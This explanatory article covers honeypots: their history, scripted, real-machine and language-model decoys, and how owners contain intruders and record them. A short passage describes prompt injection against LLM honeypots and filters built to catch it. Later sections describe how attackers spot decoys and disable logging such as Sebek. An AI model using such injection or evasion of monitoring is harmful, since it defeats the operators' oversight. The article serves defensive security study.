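# Honeypots: Observing Attackers Safely, and Making a Decoy That Passes for a Real System

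## What a honeypot is and why people build one

A honeypot is a computer system that its owner puts on a network in the hope that somebody will attack it. No customers or employees use it, so the owner can record everything that happens on it and wipe it afterwards at no loss. Companies run honeypots to detect intruders in their networks, and researchers run them to study what intruders do. A decoy is anything false that an intruder meets, from a whole machine to a single login page or planted file.

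In *Honeypots* (2003), Lance Spitzner, a security architect at Sun Microsystems, argued that a system with no authorised activity should in theory receive no traffic, so any connection to it is most likely a probe or an attack. He illustrated the gain by comparing 10,000 alerts a day from ordinary monitoring with 10 from a honeypot. Those round numbers are only illustrative, but a calculation with equally invented numbers shows where the gain comes from.

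Suppose a company's web server receives 1,000,000 connections a day, 100 of them hostile. A detector that flags 99% of hostile connections and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones will produce 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Just under 1% of the alarms are real, so whoever reads them has to check about a hundred to find one attack. A honeypot on the same network might receive 10 connections a day, nine from attackers and one from an employee who mistyped an address. The owner can treat every connection as an alarm, without a detector, and 90% of the alarms will be real.

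If a share p of connections is hostile, and the detector flags a share d of the hostile ones and a share f of the innocent ones, then the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). On the honeypot p is 0.9, but on the web server it is one in 10,000, which is so small that it largely determines the result. For 90% of the web server's alarms to be real, the company would have to cut f from 1% to about 0.001%, or one mistake in roughly 91,000 innocent connections.

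The calculation covers only the honeypot's own alarms. The hundred attacks on the web server never touch the honeypot, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the rest of the network is uncompromised. Spitzner lists this limited view among the drawbacks.

People who work on honeypots have not quite agreed on what counts as one. Spitzner (2002), in *HOSUS (Honeypot Surveillance System)*, called a honeypot a security resource "whose value lies in being probed, attacked, or compromised". Pouget, Dacier and Debar (2003), in *Honeypot, Honeynet, Honeytoken*, examined this and four rival definitions and found none satisfactory. They tested the definitions on a firewall that logs the connections it refuses, and on an old, unused server left running and monitored. Attackers hit the firewall all day, but it exists to protect something else. The old server was one of Spitzner's own examples, but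 it involves no pretence, so any definition that requires pretence excludes it. Pouget and colleagues instead proposed an environment with vulnerabilities deliberately introduced in order to observe intrusions, but they illustrated this with the logging firewall, which they had earlier said was not a honeypot. The absence of legitimate users seems a better criterion, because it includes the old server and excludes the firewall, and the alarm calculation depends on it.

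### Early history

The practice predates the term "honeypot". In August 1986 an intruder got into the computers of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, and the staff noticed because an account had appeared without a billing address. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer, and his colleagues let the intruder continue. They attached printers to the incoming lines, where even an intruder with full control of the computer could not see them, and over ten months watched him attack about 450 computers and enter more than 30.

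They traced the connections to Germany, but the intruder never stayed on the line long enough for technicians to find the telephone. So Stoll's group invented some memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, and left them in an obscure corner of the system with an alarm attached. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. A few months later, a letter asking for more documents arrived, addressed to the fictitious secretary named in the memos. Stoll likened the trick to catching flies with honey. His laboratory had a closely watched working system with some false files in it, and it doesn't meet the definition of a honeypot above because over a thousand people were using its computers for real work.

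*An Evening with Berferd* (Cheswick, 1994; first published in 1992) describes a more improvised deception. In January 1991 someone tried an old hole in the mail program of the AT&T gateway that Bill Cheswick looked after, and asked for the password file. Cheswick sent him a fake one. When the man came back five days later, Cheswick answered his commands by hand, working out how a badly run machine would have responded to each. To stay consistent, he kept a list of decisions about the machine: it was very slow, its command interpreter was not in the usual place, and it did not always respond the same way to the same command, which let him ignore valid commands when he wanted to. When the intruder tried to delete every file, Cheswick took the gateway down for a while and blamed a disk crash. The intruder persisted, and Cheswick and his colleagues later built the Jail, a walled-off part of a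 real machine with a believable set of files, and watched him there.

Both men had done it by hand, which took a great deal of time. *Fred Cohen's The Deception ToolKit (fwd)* (Cohen, 1998) announced free software that automated part of the job by answering attackers as a computer with many well-known weaknesses would. Cohen expected attackers to waste effort on false password files and defenders to see attacks coming earlier. He also reserved a network port on which a machine could announce that it was running deceptions, so that cautious attackers would go elsewhere. He expected some defenders to leave the announcement off to keep everyone guessing. He forecast that defenders would gain a hundredfold advantage if many people adopted the toolkit, but he offered no measurements.

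Spitzner began on 25 February 1999 by connecting an ordinary Linux installation to the internet to see what would happen. He recalls on the publisher's site InformIT that someone found it, probed it and broke in within 15 minutes. The intruder soon suspected something was wrong, erased the disk, including most of the record, and never returned. The Honeynet Project, a volunteer group that Spitzner founded, grew out of this. According to Watson's *Low Interaction Honeypots Revisited* (2015), when the group formed in 1999, its members knew very little about who was attacking networks, why, or with what tools. They built honeynets, which are networks of real computers for intruders to break into. Route Fifty's *Hackers make a beeline* (2001) reports that intruders compromised an average of three systems a month on one such network, which had eight addresses and was not advertised. Before the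 researchers had finished setting it up, someone had broken in and was using it to scan other people's machines.

### Warning and learning

These projects had different aims, which affect how good the deception has to be. Spitzner distinguishes production honeypots, which protect an organisation, from research honeypots, which collect information about attackers.

A honeypot that only has to warn of an intruder can be as simple as a program that listens on an address nobody uses. It raises the alarm at the first contact, so it has done its job even if the intruder recognizes the decoy a second later. A honeypot is also easier to examine after an attack than a working server, because its owner can unplug it at any time and nearly everything in its records comes from the attacker. A company often cannot take a hacked mail server offline for examination, and the server's records mix the intruder's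 actions with everyone else's.

Learning how attackers work takes much longer than detecting them, because most of what is worth knowing happens after the break-in. A researcher loses that information if the intruder becomes suspicious early, as happened with Spitzner's first machine. The wait can be long. In Stoll's case, the intruder created a privileged account on one gateway and left it alone for six months before using it. Another time, he hid programs in the system's software and came back for them almost a year later, after the administrators had closed the hole he had first used. A warning system would have done its job on the first day and recorded none of this. The deception also protects the quality of the data, because an intruder who recognises a research honeypot may stay and feed it nonsense. Spitzner gives the example of a fake chat channel with bogus conversations. This would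 leave the honeypot's owner worse off than if the intruder had left.

Some owners mainly want to waste the attacker's time. Cheswick wanted his intruder to spend more hours on the problem than he did himself, partly to give administrators at Stanford University, whose machines the intruder was using as a base, time to lock them down. A decoy built for this purpose must be convincing enough to hold an attacker's attention, but its owner need not learn anything from it.

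### Related tools

A honeytoken is a false credential, file or record whose use raises an alarm. Pouget and colleagues describe a hospital that adds an invented patient named John F. Kennedy to its database. No doctor has a reason to open the record, so anyone who does is probably snooping. They count honeytokens as a kind of honeypot, but separate terms are more useful because a honeytoken can sit on a machine full of legitimate users, as Stoll's memos did.

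A malware sandbox is a closed machine in which an analyst runs a suspicious program to see which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. The analyst already has the program, whereas the owner of a honeypot has to wait for an attacker to target it. A cyber range is a closed network of practice targets, used to train or test attackers and defenders. The attackers are there by arrangement and normally know that it is an exercise, so their behaviour is much better evidence of what they can do than of what they would do to a stranger's computer.

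### The course of an intrusion and the levels of interaction

An intruder usually scans for targets, breaks into a machine, explores it, moves on to other machines, and finally steals data or does damage. Stoll's intruder went through all these stages. He tried to log in to hundreds of computers under common account names such as "guest", and got into about 5% of them with default names and passwords. He then used known flaws, including one in a popular text editor, to gain a system manager's privileges. He searched the files for words like "nuclear" and "norad" and copied what he wanted. He also looked for passwords that people had left in files and email, and used them to get into the next machine.

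Security teams use more formal versions of this sequence. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, mentions two. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, describes an attack as a series of successive steps. ATT&CK, a catalogue released in 2015 by the research organisation MITRE, groups observed behaviour under 14 aims and does not require them to occur in a set order. ATT&CK fits Stoll's intruder better, since he returned to scanning from every new machine he took.

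How much of the sequence a honeypot can record depends on how much it lets the intruder do. This freedom is usually called interaction and divided into three levels. The table simplifies one that Pouget and colleagues took from Spitzner's book.

| Level | What the intruder can do | What the owner records | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Connect and receive a few scripted replies | Connection attempts | Low |
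| Medium | Hold a longer exchange with imitated services, with no real operating system to take over | Requests | Medium |
| High | Take over a complete real machine | Everything | High |

A low-interaction honeypot records little beyond scanning and attempts at entry. Only a high-interaction one properly records exploration and movement to other machines. The levels are not sharply separated. Spitzner classed Honeyd, a program that imitates computers on unused addresses, as low interaction, while Pouget and colleagues classed it as medium and added that the level depends on the configuration. Spitzner later dropped the middle level.

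For most of this history, the intruder was a person or a script that a person had left running. Bridges and colleagues now add attackers that run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to generate more of it, including computer commands. An LLM by itself only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when it pursues a goal in a loop, writing a command, reading the result and writing the next command. The harness is the software around the LLM that gives it the goal, runs its commands, returns the output and determines which tools the agent has. The same LLM can look much more or less capable in a different harness. Defenders can also use LLMs to make up a decoy's replies, which is roughly what Cheswick did by hand.

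### Realism against safety

Whoever controls a real computer can install programs on it and connect to other machines. A honeypot must allow this to be convincing but restrict it to be safe, which Bridges and colleagues call the field's fundamental paradox. The restrictions also put attackers off. According to *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, attackers avoid honeypots because they expose the attackers' methods and make it hard to launch further attacks. An intruder who finds that nothing he sends out arrives has much less use for the machine and a strong hint that it is a honeypot.

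Stoll disguised the limits. When the intruder seemed about to enter a sensitive computer or download a sensitive file, the staff could inject noise into the line so that it looked like a bad connection. This worked only while somebody was watching. Before the laboratory detected him, the intruder had entered a computer that controlled a medical experiment in real time, and Stoll believed a patient might have been severely injured.

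Cheswick's Jail was neither fully convincing nor fully safe. He and his colleagues removed several standard programs that would have shown the intruder too much, such as those that list the running processes and the users logged in. A careful intruder would have noticed they were missing, but this one assumed the gateway was just a strange system. The intruder then used the Jail to attack about a hundred other sites. He broke into none of them, and only three noticed and called to complain. After Cheswick explained what he was doing, the administrators of those three sites asked him to keep the Jail open, because he could at least send them a log of the attack. His own management, which had never approved of letting the intruder in, had him shut it down.

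## How a decoy produces its answers: scripts, real machines and language models

Cheswick first typed his gateway's replies himself and later moved the intruder into a walled-off part of a real machine. Most honeypot designers since then have automated one of these methods, either by writing a program that returns prepared replies or by giving the intruder a real computer. Since late 2022, some have used an LLM to generate the replies.

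To see how the three designs differ, suppose an intruder finds a machine that accepts SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote computer and typing commands. He guesses the administrator's password and gets a shell, the program that reads commands and prints their results. He types `ls`, which lists the files. Then he uses `wget`, a common download tool, to fetch a program from his own server, and runs it. The program is a bot, which contacts a second server, its controller, and waits for instructions.

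This intruder can check what the shell prints against his own systems. His server's logs should show the download, and the bot should report to the controller within seconds.

### Scripted replies

Before logging in, an attacker will probably scan the network, and a scripted decoy can do very well at this stage. Niels Provos's program Honeyd, described in *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (2004), imitates thousands of computers from a single machine. The owner has the router send traffic for unused addresses to Honeyd and assigns each address a template. The template sets the operating system to imitate, the ports (numbered entry points for services) to leave open, and a script for each service. When someone connects, Honeyd starts the script, passes it whatever the visitor sends, and returns the script's output.

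Imitating the operating system is harder. Attackers use a scanner called Nmap to guess a machine's operating system from small peculiarities in its network traffic. Systems differ, for example, in how they number the data in a new connection and in how much data they offer to receive at once. Nmap runs nine tests and looks up the results in a database of known systems. Honeyd uses the same database in reverse. If the template specifies NetBSD, Honeyd looks up the results a NetBSD machine would give and rewrites its outgoing packet headers to match.

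Nmap collects six starting numbers from a machine and examines the differences between them, so Honeyd has to remember the last number that each imaginary machine used. It derives the next one from a formula that gives a spread like that of the system it imitates. Some operating systems garble the headers they quote in error messages, and Honeyd garbles them in the same way. It can also simulate routers between the machines, with delays and lost packets, so that a mapping tool finds a plausible network. Provos wanted to simulate "just enough to deceive adversaries", and didn't try to reproduce a network faithfully.

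To test this, Provos set up a virtual machine for each of the 600 distinct systems in Nmap's database and scanned them all with Nmap. It named the right system in 555 cases, gave a list that included it in 37, and got eight wrong. But Honeyd had taken its answers from the same database that Nmap used to identify systems, so the test shows that Honeyd could fool that version of Nmap and is much weaker evidence that it could fool an attacker who measures something else. Provos suggested that such an attacker might measure how machines react to congestion, because real systems probably differ in this and Honeyd's machines all react alike.

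The main advantage of simulating machines this way is that it takes little computing power. On a 1.1 GHz Pentium III, Honeyd handled over 2,000 connections a second. It processed a packet in 0.022 milliseconds with 1,000 simulated machines configured, and in 0.032 milliseconds with 250,000. Each extra machine uses almost no resources because it consists of a template and a few stored numbers.

For the same reason, the intruder can do little on the decoy. A Honeyd script can record his attempt to connect, but Honeyd itself has no shell or files for him to use. Even if he compromises a simulated service, there is no complete system behind it.

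Cowrie, written by Michel Oosterhof, continues the imitation after the intruder logs in. It implements SSH, so the encrypted connection is real, and the owner chooses which passwords it accepts. When the intruder types `ls`, Cowrie looks up the current directory in a fake file system and prints the entries in the format of the real command. The files exist only as entries in a list. If the intruder creates or deletes a file, Cowrie updates the list for that session, and the next `ls` shows the change.

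In a scripted decoy, a command works only if a programmer has written an imitation of it. Cowrie's developers add only commands that they have seen attackers use, and in January 2018 it imitated 34 of them, none completely. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, but it means that Cowrie works best on attackers who repeat what earlier ones did. Bridges and colleagues report that Ragsdale and Boppana (2023) replayed the commands of whole attacks against several honeypots to see how far each would get before a command failed. Cowrie often failed within the first few commands.

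When an intruder downloads a program, Cowrie can fetch the file itself and keep a copy, so the request appears in the intruder's records and the owner gets a sample to examine in a malware sandbox. The imitation ends when the intruder runs the program, because Cowrie has no operating system to run it on. Whatever appears on the screen comes from a script, and the bot never contacts its controller. If the attack is automated and working through thousands of addresses, nobody may notice, but a person watching the controller would see that the bot hadn't connected.

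Owners often install such programs as a package. Deutsche Telekom maintains T-Pot, which bundles many honeypots and has included Cowrie since 2016. The company compares a low-interaction honeypot to a film set, where the doors may open and the windows show furnished rooms, but a visitor who steps inside finds scaffolding. T-Pot has consisted mostly of low-interaction honeypots because they are easy to run.

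### Real machines

On a real-machine honeypot, the intruder logs in to an ordinary SSH server, `ls` reads a real disk, `wget` opens a real connection and the processor executes any bot the intruder downloads, so nobody has to write the replies. The owner also learns things that a script can't reveal. Vrable, Ma and colleagues (2005) point out in *Scalability, Fidelity, and Containment in the Potemkin Virtual Honeyfarm* that a decoy which doesn't run the attacked software can't show whether an attack succeeds, why it works, or what the attacker's program does afterwards.

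The false parts of the machine are its contents, since nobody really works on it, and any limits on outbound traffic. The bot's report to its controller is outbound traffic, so those limits determine whether the intruder receives it. The owner may have good reasons to block it.

A real machine also needs cleaning, because an intruder may change passwords, delete files or install software. Vrable and colleagues note that bots routinely fix the weakness they used to get in, to keep competitors out. Without cleaning, the next intruder would find these changes. ITPro Today's *Honeyd for Windows* describes the usual remedy, which is to keep a clean copy of the honeypot's disk and write it back after each break-in.

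Virtual machines make this much easier. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and one physical server can run several. The program that runs them, the virtual machine monitor, can freeze a machine, save it, or restore an earlier copy. Like Stoll's printers, it also sits outside the machines being watched, so it can record memory, disk and network activity even when the intruder controls everything inside.

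Real machines need much more hardware than Honeyd. The largest real-machine honeypot that Vrable and colleagues knew of, run by the security company Symantec, needed 40 servers to cover 2,000 addresses. With Honeyd, Provos had individually configured about 65,000 addresses on one old processor.

Putting a simple decoy in front of a more elaborate one can save resources. Honeyd can act as a proxy, a program that relays traffic between two others, by forwarding a connection to a real server. Cowrie can also relay a session to a separate system and record it on the way. Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2004), in *A Hybrid Honeypot Architecture for Scalable Network Monitoring*, proposed a worldwide system in which low-interaction honeypots filter the traffic for a smaller number of real machines. Provos describes a similar filter, which forwards a connection only once the visitor has completed it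 and discards data that matches something already known.

In such a system, only Honeyd would respond to the intruder's scan. A virtual machine would then handle his login and produce everything he saw afterwards. The two have to match, because if Honeyd imitates NetBSD during the scan and the intruder then logs in to Linux, he learns more from the mismatch than he would from either decoy alone.

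### Potemkin: creating machines on demand

Vrable and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a prototype that saved resources by creating a machine only when traffic arrived for its address. A honeypot spends nearly all its time waiting, so most of the machines didn't need to exist at any given moment. They named the prototype Potemkin, after the sham villages with which Grigory Potemkin supposedly impressed Catherine the Great.

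When the intruder's first packet arrives, there is no machine at the address. A gateway, which handles all traffic, selects a server and sends the packet there. The server already holds a reference machine with its software running. The server copies this machine, gives the copy the address the intruder was trying to reach, and delivers the packet to it. This took 521 milliseconds from request to reply, but later packets to the same machine did not have this delay. The researchers thought they could eventually cut the copying time to well below 30 milliseconds.

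Each new machine shares the memory of the reference machine, and the server makes a private copy of a block only when the new machine tries to change it. Copying all of the memory each time would fill a server quickly. In one test, a machine with 128 megabytes of memory changed 3.7 megabytes, or about 3%, during a short remote login with some file operations. Serving a web page changed 2.7 megabytes. By these figures, each server, with two gigabytes of memory, could hold hundreds of machines, perhaps about 1,500 if they did almost nothing.

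Recycling machines also saved resources. The researchers simulated the system on two days of recorded traffic to 65,536 addresses, removing each machine after a period without traffic. With a five-minute limit, the system would have needed up to 62,960 machines at once, because scanners try nearly every address. The researchers then added a filter that let through only one packet a minute from the same source to the same service, and the maximum fell to 1,745.

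Potemkin also ran on live traffic, with nine servers behind the gateway, and created more than 2,100 machines in ten minutes. It was far from ready for regular use. It ran only Linux, kept its files in memory because it lacked reliable disks, and still had "various crashes, overloads, and hangs". But it weakened the assumption that an owner had to choose between many shallow decoys and a few deep ones.

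Recycling machines works well against worms, which attack as soon as they make contact, but less well against patient intruders. Stoll's intruder created an account and left it alone for six months. On Potemkin, he would have returned to a fresh copy without the account, unless the system had detected the break-in and kept his machine. For attackers who scan first and return later, the gateway can at least make sure that an address always appears to run the same software.

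### Replies from a language model

An LLM can produce a plausible reply to commands that no programmer has prepared for. In December 2022, McKee and Noever gave ChatGPT simple instructions to perform ten honeypot tasks. Sladić and colleagues built the first working system, shelLM, which they describe in *LLM in the Shell* (2024). It sent each command to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, along with the session so far, and showed the intruder the model's reply.

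Designers have since put more and more ordinary software around the model. From the systems published up to October 2025, Bridges and colleagues derived a common architecture. In a honeypot of this kind, the intruder's commands take roughly the following path:

1. A conventional program handles the SSH connection and the password, and passes on each command as text. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *HoneyGPT*, reuse Cowrie for this step.
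2. A filter decides whether the command should reach the model at all. It diverts known scanning scripts, and tries to catch prompt injection, which is text written to make the model drop its role and follow the intruder's instructions.
3. If the reply is simple or the honeypot has stored it from an earlier occasion, a script sends it without calling the model.
4. Otherwise, the software looks up the state of the session, such as the current directory and the files that the intruder has created. It also selects the parts of the conversation that still matter.
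5. It combines these with a description of the imaginary machine and the new command into a prompt.
6. The model writes the output. Some designs add a check here. Johnson and colleagues (2024) use a separate LLM session for it, and a 2026 system called AdvancedShelLM has one model write the reply and another verify it.
7. The honeypot sends the reply, logs the exchange and updates its record of the session.

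The filter is needed mainly because each call to a commercial model costs money and takes time. An attacker who sends commands fast enough can overload the honeypot or run up its owner's bill, which researchers call a denial-of-wallet attack. This can happen even if the attacker doesn't intend it. *HoneyLLM* (Guan, Cao and Zhu, 2024) found that ordinary attack traffic on a honeypot exceeded model providers' request limits. According to Bridges and colleagues, no open-source system yet combined all the parts of the architecture.

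### Keeping the state outside the model

The prompt includes a record of the session because an LLM retains nothing between calls. If the intruder creates a file and then types `ls`, the model can list the file only if the prompt mentions it. The model also generates each reply afresh and with some randomness, so it may invent one set of files now and a different set a minute later. Cheswick kept a list of decisions about his imaginary machine for much the same reason.

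The simplest remedy is to send the model the whole conversation with each new command, as shelLM did. If each exchange adds t words, by the end of a session of n commands the honeypot has resent tn(n − 1)/2 words of old conversation. Doubling the number of commands therefore roughly quadruples the amount of old text the model has to process. Eventually the conversation exceeds what the model can process at once, and the honeypot has to leave some of it out.

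HoneyGPT keeps the consequences of commands separately from the conversation. For the i-th command, it asks the model for three things:

(Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Fᵢ) = LLM(P, S, Qᵢ, SRᵢ, Hᵢ)

Here P stands for the general instructions, S for the description of the machine, Qᵢ for the intruder's command, SRᵢ for the list of changes made so far and Hᵢ for the earlier exchanges. The model returns the text to display (Aᵢ), the change the command would have made to the machine (Cᵢ) and a score for its importance (Fᵢ), from 0 for reading a file to 4 for changing a password. The intruder sees only Aᵢ, and the software adds Cᵢ to the list.

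When the prompt gets too long, HoneyGPT drops the least important exchanges. It multiplies each exchange's score by a factor w, smaller than 1, for every command that has followed, so older exchanges count for less. Wang and colleagues want a new command to outweigh a more serious one from three steps earlier, which requires F(old) × w³ < F(new). (They print w³ on the side of the new command, apparently by mistake.) Creating a file scores 1 and changing a password scores 4, so w must be below about 0.63 for a new file to outweigh a password change three steps earlier. The list of changes is short enough to keep in full, so even if HoneyGPT drops the exchange in which the intruder changed the password, the prompt still records the change.

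Pranjay Malhotra's *LLMHoney* (2025) goes further and keeps the files outside the model, in an ordinary data structure. It answers common commands from that structure and calls the model only for unusual ones.

When several programs answer the same intruder, they need a shared record of the system's state. *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) divides the commands between Cowrie, a small LLM on the owner's computer and a larger commercial one. Its shared record tracks the current directory, files, installed programs, users, security settings and running services. The researchers tested it with 29 pairs of commands. In each pair, the second command depended on the first, and a different program answered each command. The second reply counted as correct if it matched the output of a real Linux machine. All the second replies were correct with the shared record, compared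 with between 14.9% and 79.3% without it, depending on which programs were paired.

The low figures are unsurprising, because the second program had no other information about what the first had done. The experiment doesn't show how well a single model would keep track of a long conversation that it could see in full. A perfect score on paired commands also doesn't rule out errors in the record, which is partly built from the model's own replies. If a reply wrongly shows that a program installed successfully, the error will enter the record, and all later replies will be consistent with it.

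### What the model cannot do

For the invented intruder, the login and the file listing may go smoothly. When he runs `wget`, the model can print a convincing progress bar and a message that the download has finished, but it can't open a connection. Ragsdale and Boppana noted that an attacker can tell the honeypot isn't executing his commands because no traffic leaves it. The intruder only has to check his own server, where no request has arrived. A bare LLM does worse than Cowrie in this respect, and its owner doesn't get a copy of the bot. The obvious fix is to have a conventional program do the downloading, but then the honeypot needs containment again.

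Running the bot is worse, because the model has only the program's name and supposed source, not the program itself. It can guess at some output, but the bot won't report to its controller, and the session log will contain a guess about what the bot did, which isn't evidence of its behaviour.

A smaller problem is that a model returning one block of text per command cannot easily imitate programs that redraw the screen continuously, such as the process monitor `top`, or that need a running dialogue, such as the text editor `vim`. Timing is also difficult, and Safargalieva and colleagues found that their honeypot for seven protocols was sometimes unrealistically slow and at other times unusually fast.

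### Early tests and later ones

The first tests of LLM honeypots used models that are now several generations old, so their results may not apply to current models. The tests also measured different things. Sladić and colleagues asked 12 experts to use shelLM, and the experts often failed to identify its replies as simulated.

*Don't Stop Believin'* (Weber, Feger and Pilgermann, 2024) used a stricter test. Five graduate students in computer science judged GPT-3.5's replies one at a time as convincing or not. The test included over 1,400 different exchanges covering 230 basic commands, and Bridges and colleagues report that 52% were convincing. Long commands and commands that combined several others caused the most trouble. If each reply had an independent 52% chance of convincing an intruder, he would get five convincing replies in a row only about 4% of the time. Real intruders would probably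 get a higher share of convincing replies, since they repeat a few common commands, while the graders judged each exchange once.

Unlike a grader, an attacker may not be looking for mistakes. Guan and colleagues ran their honeypot on the internet for three weeks with various models, alongside a version that used only Cowrie. They excluded scanning, which made up 99.2% of all activity. In the remaining sessions, attackers typed an average of 2.96 commands on the Cowrie version and 5.83 on the best LLM version, a statistically significant difference. But the comparison somewhat favors LLMs because it uses the most successful of several models. Short sessions are also hard to interpret, since the attacker may have recognized the decoy or his script may simply have finished.

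HoneyGPT also ran beside Cowrie on the internet, for three months according to Wang and colleagues but four weeks according to Bridges and colleagues. Attackers stayed longer on HoneyGPT and used six techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue that they had not used on Cowrie. The additional techniques are better evidence than session length alone, because an attacker who types twice as many commands may only be repeating the same ones.

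T-Pot now includes two LLM honeypots. Beelzebub can imitate SSH, and Galah answers web requests. Deutsche Telekom wrote in 2025 that such systems make the effort and risks of high-interaction honeypots "a thing of the past", but it offered no measurements. The claim is too strong for owners who need to see an intruder's programs run.

The most direct comparison so far is in *HydraPoT* (October 2026). Saengtong and colleagues took 2,179 commands from 109 recorded attacks and compared each system's replies with those of a real Linux machine. Cowrie's replies were identical in 25% of cases, the small local model's in 23%, and those of the commercial model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, in 31%. These figures understate how closely all three resemble the real machine, since a different time or process number is enough to prevent a match. On a measure of textual similarity that runs up to 1, they scored 0.57,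 0.59 and 0.70 respectively.

A language model therefore has a moderate advantage over a script, though a small model may have none. The commands came from recorded attacks, many of them presumably automated, and Cowrie's developers prepare for that kind of traffic. The advantage might be larger with an intruder who did something original.

Cost seems a minor obstacle at ordinary rates of attack. Sending all 2,179 commands to the commercial model cost $1.98. The mixed arrangement sent it only 531, which cut the total cost to $0.54 and lowered the similarity score from 0.70 to 0.66. At 1,000 commands a day, the owner would save about $241 a year, enough for only a few hours of an administrator's time. The arrangement is more useful as protection against flooding, since a million commands a day would cost about $900 a day at the commercial model's rate.

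Saengtong and colleagues left deployment against real attackers to future work. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a deployed honeypot that uses an LLM differently, as part of the bait. It attracts attacks aimed at exposed LLM servers, particularly those running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own computer.

Bridges and colleagues doubt that LLM honeypots suit the attackers researchers have mostly tested them against. Simple scripts rarely do anything that needs an LLM to answer, and skilled people will find the missing functions. They conjecture that the proper target is the AI agent, which may spend a long time exploring a consistent fake system. *Honeyval* (2026) tests website decoys against such agents.

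The table compares the three designs in their pure form, although many working systems combine them.

| Design | Fidelity | Risk to others | Running cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted (Honeyd, Cowrie) | Good for the probes and commands that its programmers expected; cannot run the intruder's programs | Low; there is no operating system to take over | Very low; one old processor covered thousands of addresses | Fast; Honeyd took 0.02 to 0.03 milliseconds per packet |
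| Real machine (virtual machines, Potemkin) | Complete, apart from invented contents and limits on outbound traffic | High; the intruder can attack other systems unless containment stops him | High; servers, restoration and supervision, though Potemkin reduced the hardware | Close to normal; Potemkin's first reply took about half a second |
| LLM (shelLM, HoneyGPT) | Plausible text for most commands, with no downloads or running programs behind it | Low, as long as the software around the model executes nothing for the intruder | About $0.90 per 1,000 commands with the commercial model that Saengtong and colleagues used | Often slower than a real shell, and irregular |

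## Containing the intruder and recording the intrusion

Anyone who gives intruders a real machine has to keep them from using it against other people and has to record what they do on it. The Honeynet Project's *Know Your Enemy* (2005) calls these tasks data control and data capture. The owner has to do both without the intruder noticing. If the two conflict, data control comes first, so an owner who is losing control of an intruder should shut the honeypot down, even if the recording has become interesting.

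Groups that run honeypots in several places have a third job, data collection, which means combining the records from all of them. The Honeynet Project claims that this increases the records' value "exponentially", but it gives no figures. The equipment can be modest. In *HoneyBot Services*, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes its distributed service, which runs low-interaction honeypots on small embedded devices.

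### What happens to an outgoing connection

In the Honeynet Project's design, all traffic to and from the honeypots passes through one gateway. The gateway is a bridge, which joins two parts of the same network and has no address of its own on either side. It doesn't show up as an extra step when an intruder traces the route to another machine.

When an intruder who has taken over a honeypot tries to connect to a computer elsewhere, the gateway lets the connection through and counts it. It has to allow some connections because intruders want to download tools, send email and join chat channels, and the owner learns little from one who can do none of this. A companion *Know Your Enemy* paper from the Honeynet Project (2005) gives the default limits. Each honeypot can open 15 connections a day over TCP, the protocol that carries web pages, email and remote logins, with separate limits for other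 kinds of traffic. Once the intruder has used all 15, the gateway blocks further attempts, then allows one new connection about every 96 minutes. By this description, the intruder could make about 30 connections in the first 24 hours.

This kind of limit works well against attacks that need many connections. If a worm tries random addresses and one in a thousand is vulnerable, 15 attempts have about a 1.5% chance of infecting a machine. But the limit does little against an intruder who already has a list of 15 vulnerable machines. It also doesn't restrict how much data each connection carries. To address this, the Honeynet Project lists tools that slow the honeypot's traffic by limiting how many packets an intruder can send.

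The gateway also uses a program called Snort_inline to compare the contents of every outgoing packet with a list of known attacks. Snort_inline can either drop a matching packet or alter it so that the attack no longer works. An altered attack reaches the target and fails for no obvious reason, which is less suspicious to the intruder than a packet that disappears. The owner loads only rules that describe actual attacks, because blocking ordinary requests too would leave the intruder unable to do anything. Snort_inline can't stop an attack that isn't on the list.

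Researchers can also redirect an intruder's outgoing connections to an imitation of the internet. A decoy that relays email, for example, can deliver it to a fake mail server. Potemkin's gateway could do this for any destination by creating a new virtual machine that took over the target's address. An intruder or worm could then attack what looked like a stranger's computer while the traffic stayed inside the researchers' network, and the researchers could watch the infection spread.

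All of these mechanisms can break. The Honeynet Project therefore wants the gateway to fail closed, so that nothing gets out if a program crashes or a disk fills up. In its 2002 *Requirements*, the group had already asked for at least two layers of control, and for both manual and automatic control. It considers constant supervision necessary and warns that no combination of measures eliminates the risk.

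### Where to record from

The gateway's connection log usually gives the first sign of a break-in, because a honeypot has almost no reason to contact anyone. The log shows who connected to whom but not what they sent, so the owner also copies every packet. The Honeynet Project's *Standards* require this as a minimum for all its honeynets. The copying takes place outside the honeypot, so an intruder can't see it or delete the copies.

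Network recording became less useful once intruders started to encrypt their sessions. If someone logs in over SSH, the recording shows when he connected, from where and how much data he sent, but none of his commands. It also misses anything he does on the machine that produces no traffic, such as reading files or changing passwords.

The Honeynet Project developed Sebek to record intruders' commands even when they arrive encrypted. Sebek is a hidden addition to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and it copies the commands once the honeypot has decrypted them. By default it captures all activity on the system, though the owner can restrict it to keystrokes. It sends the data over the network to the gateway rather than storing it on the honeypot's disk, where the intruder might find it. It also hides these packets from programs running on the honeypot. Every honeypot on the network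 needs Sebek, because an intruder who takes over one without it can watch the packets from all the others.

Sebek's weakness is that it runs on the same machine the intruder is using. He may have full control of the system and could find the altered kernel. In the abstract for a 2004 conference talk, *Anti-Honeypot Technology*, Holz wrote that attackers could recognise honeypots with simple techniques and to some extent disable their logging. If the owner relied on Sebek alone, the record might stop just as the intruder became careful.

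The owner can avoid this by recording from the virtual machine monitor, which the intruder can't reach unless he finds a flaw in it. Tal Garfinkel and Mendel Rosenblum called this technique virtual machine introspection in a 2003 paper on intrusion detection.

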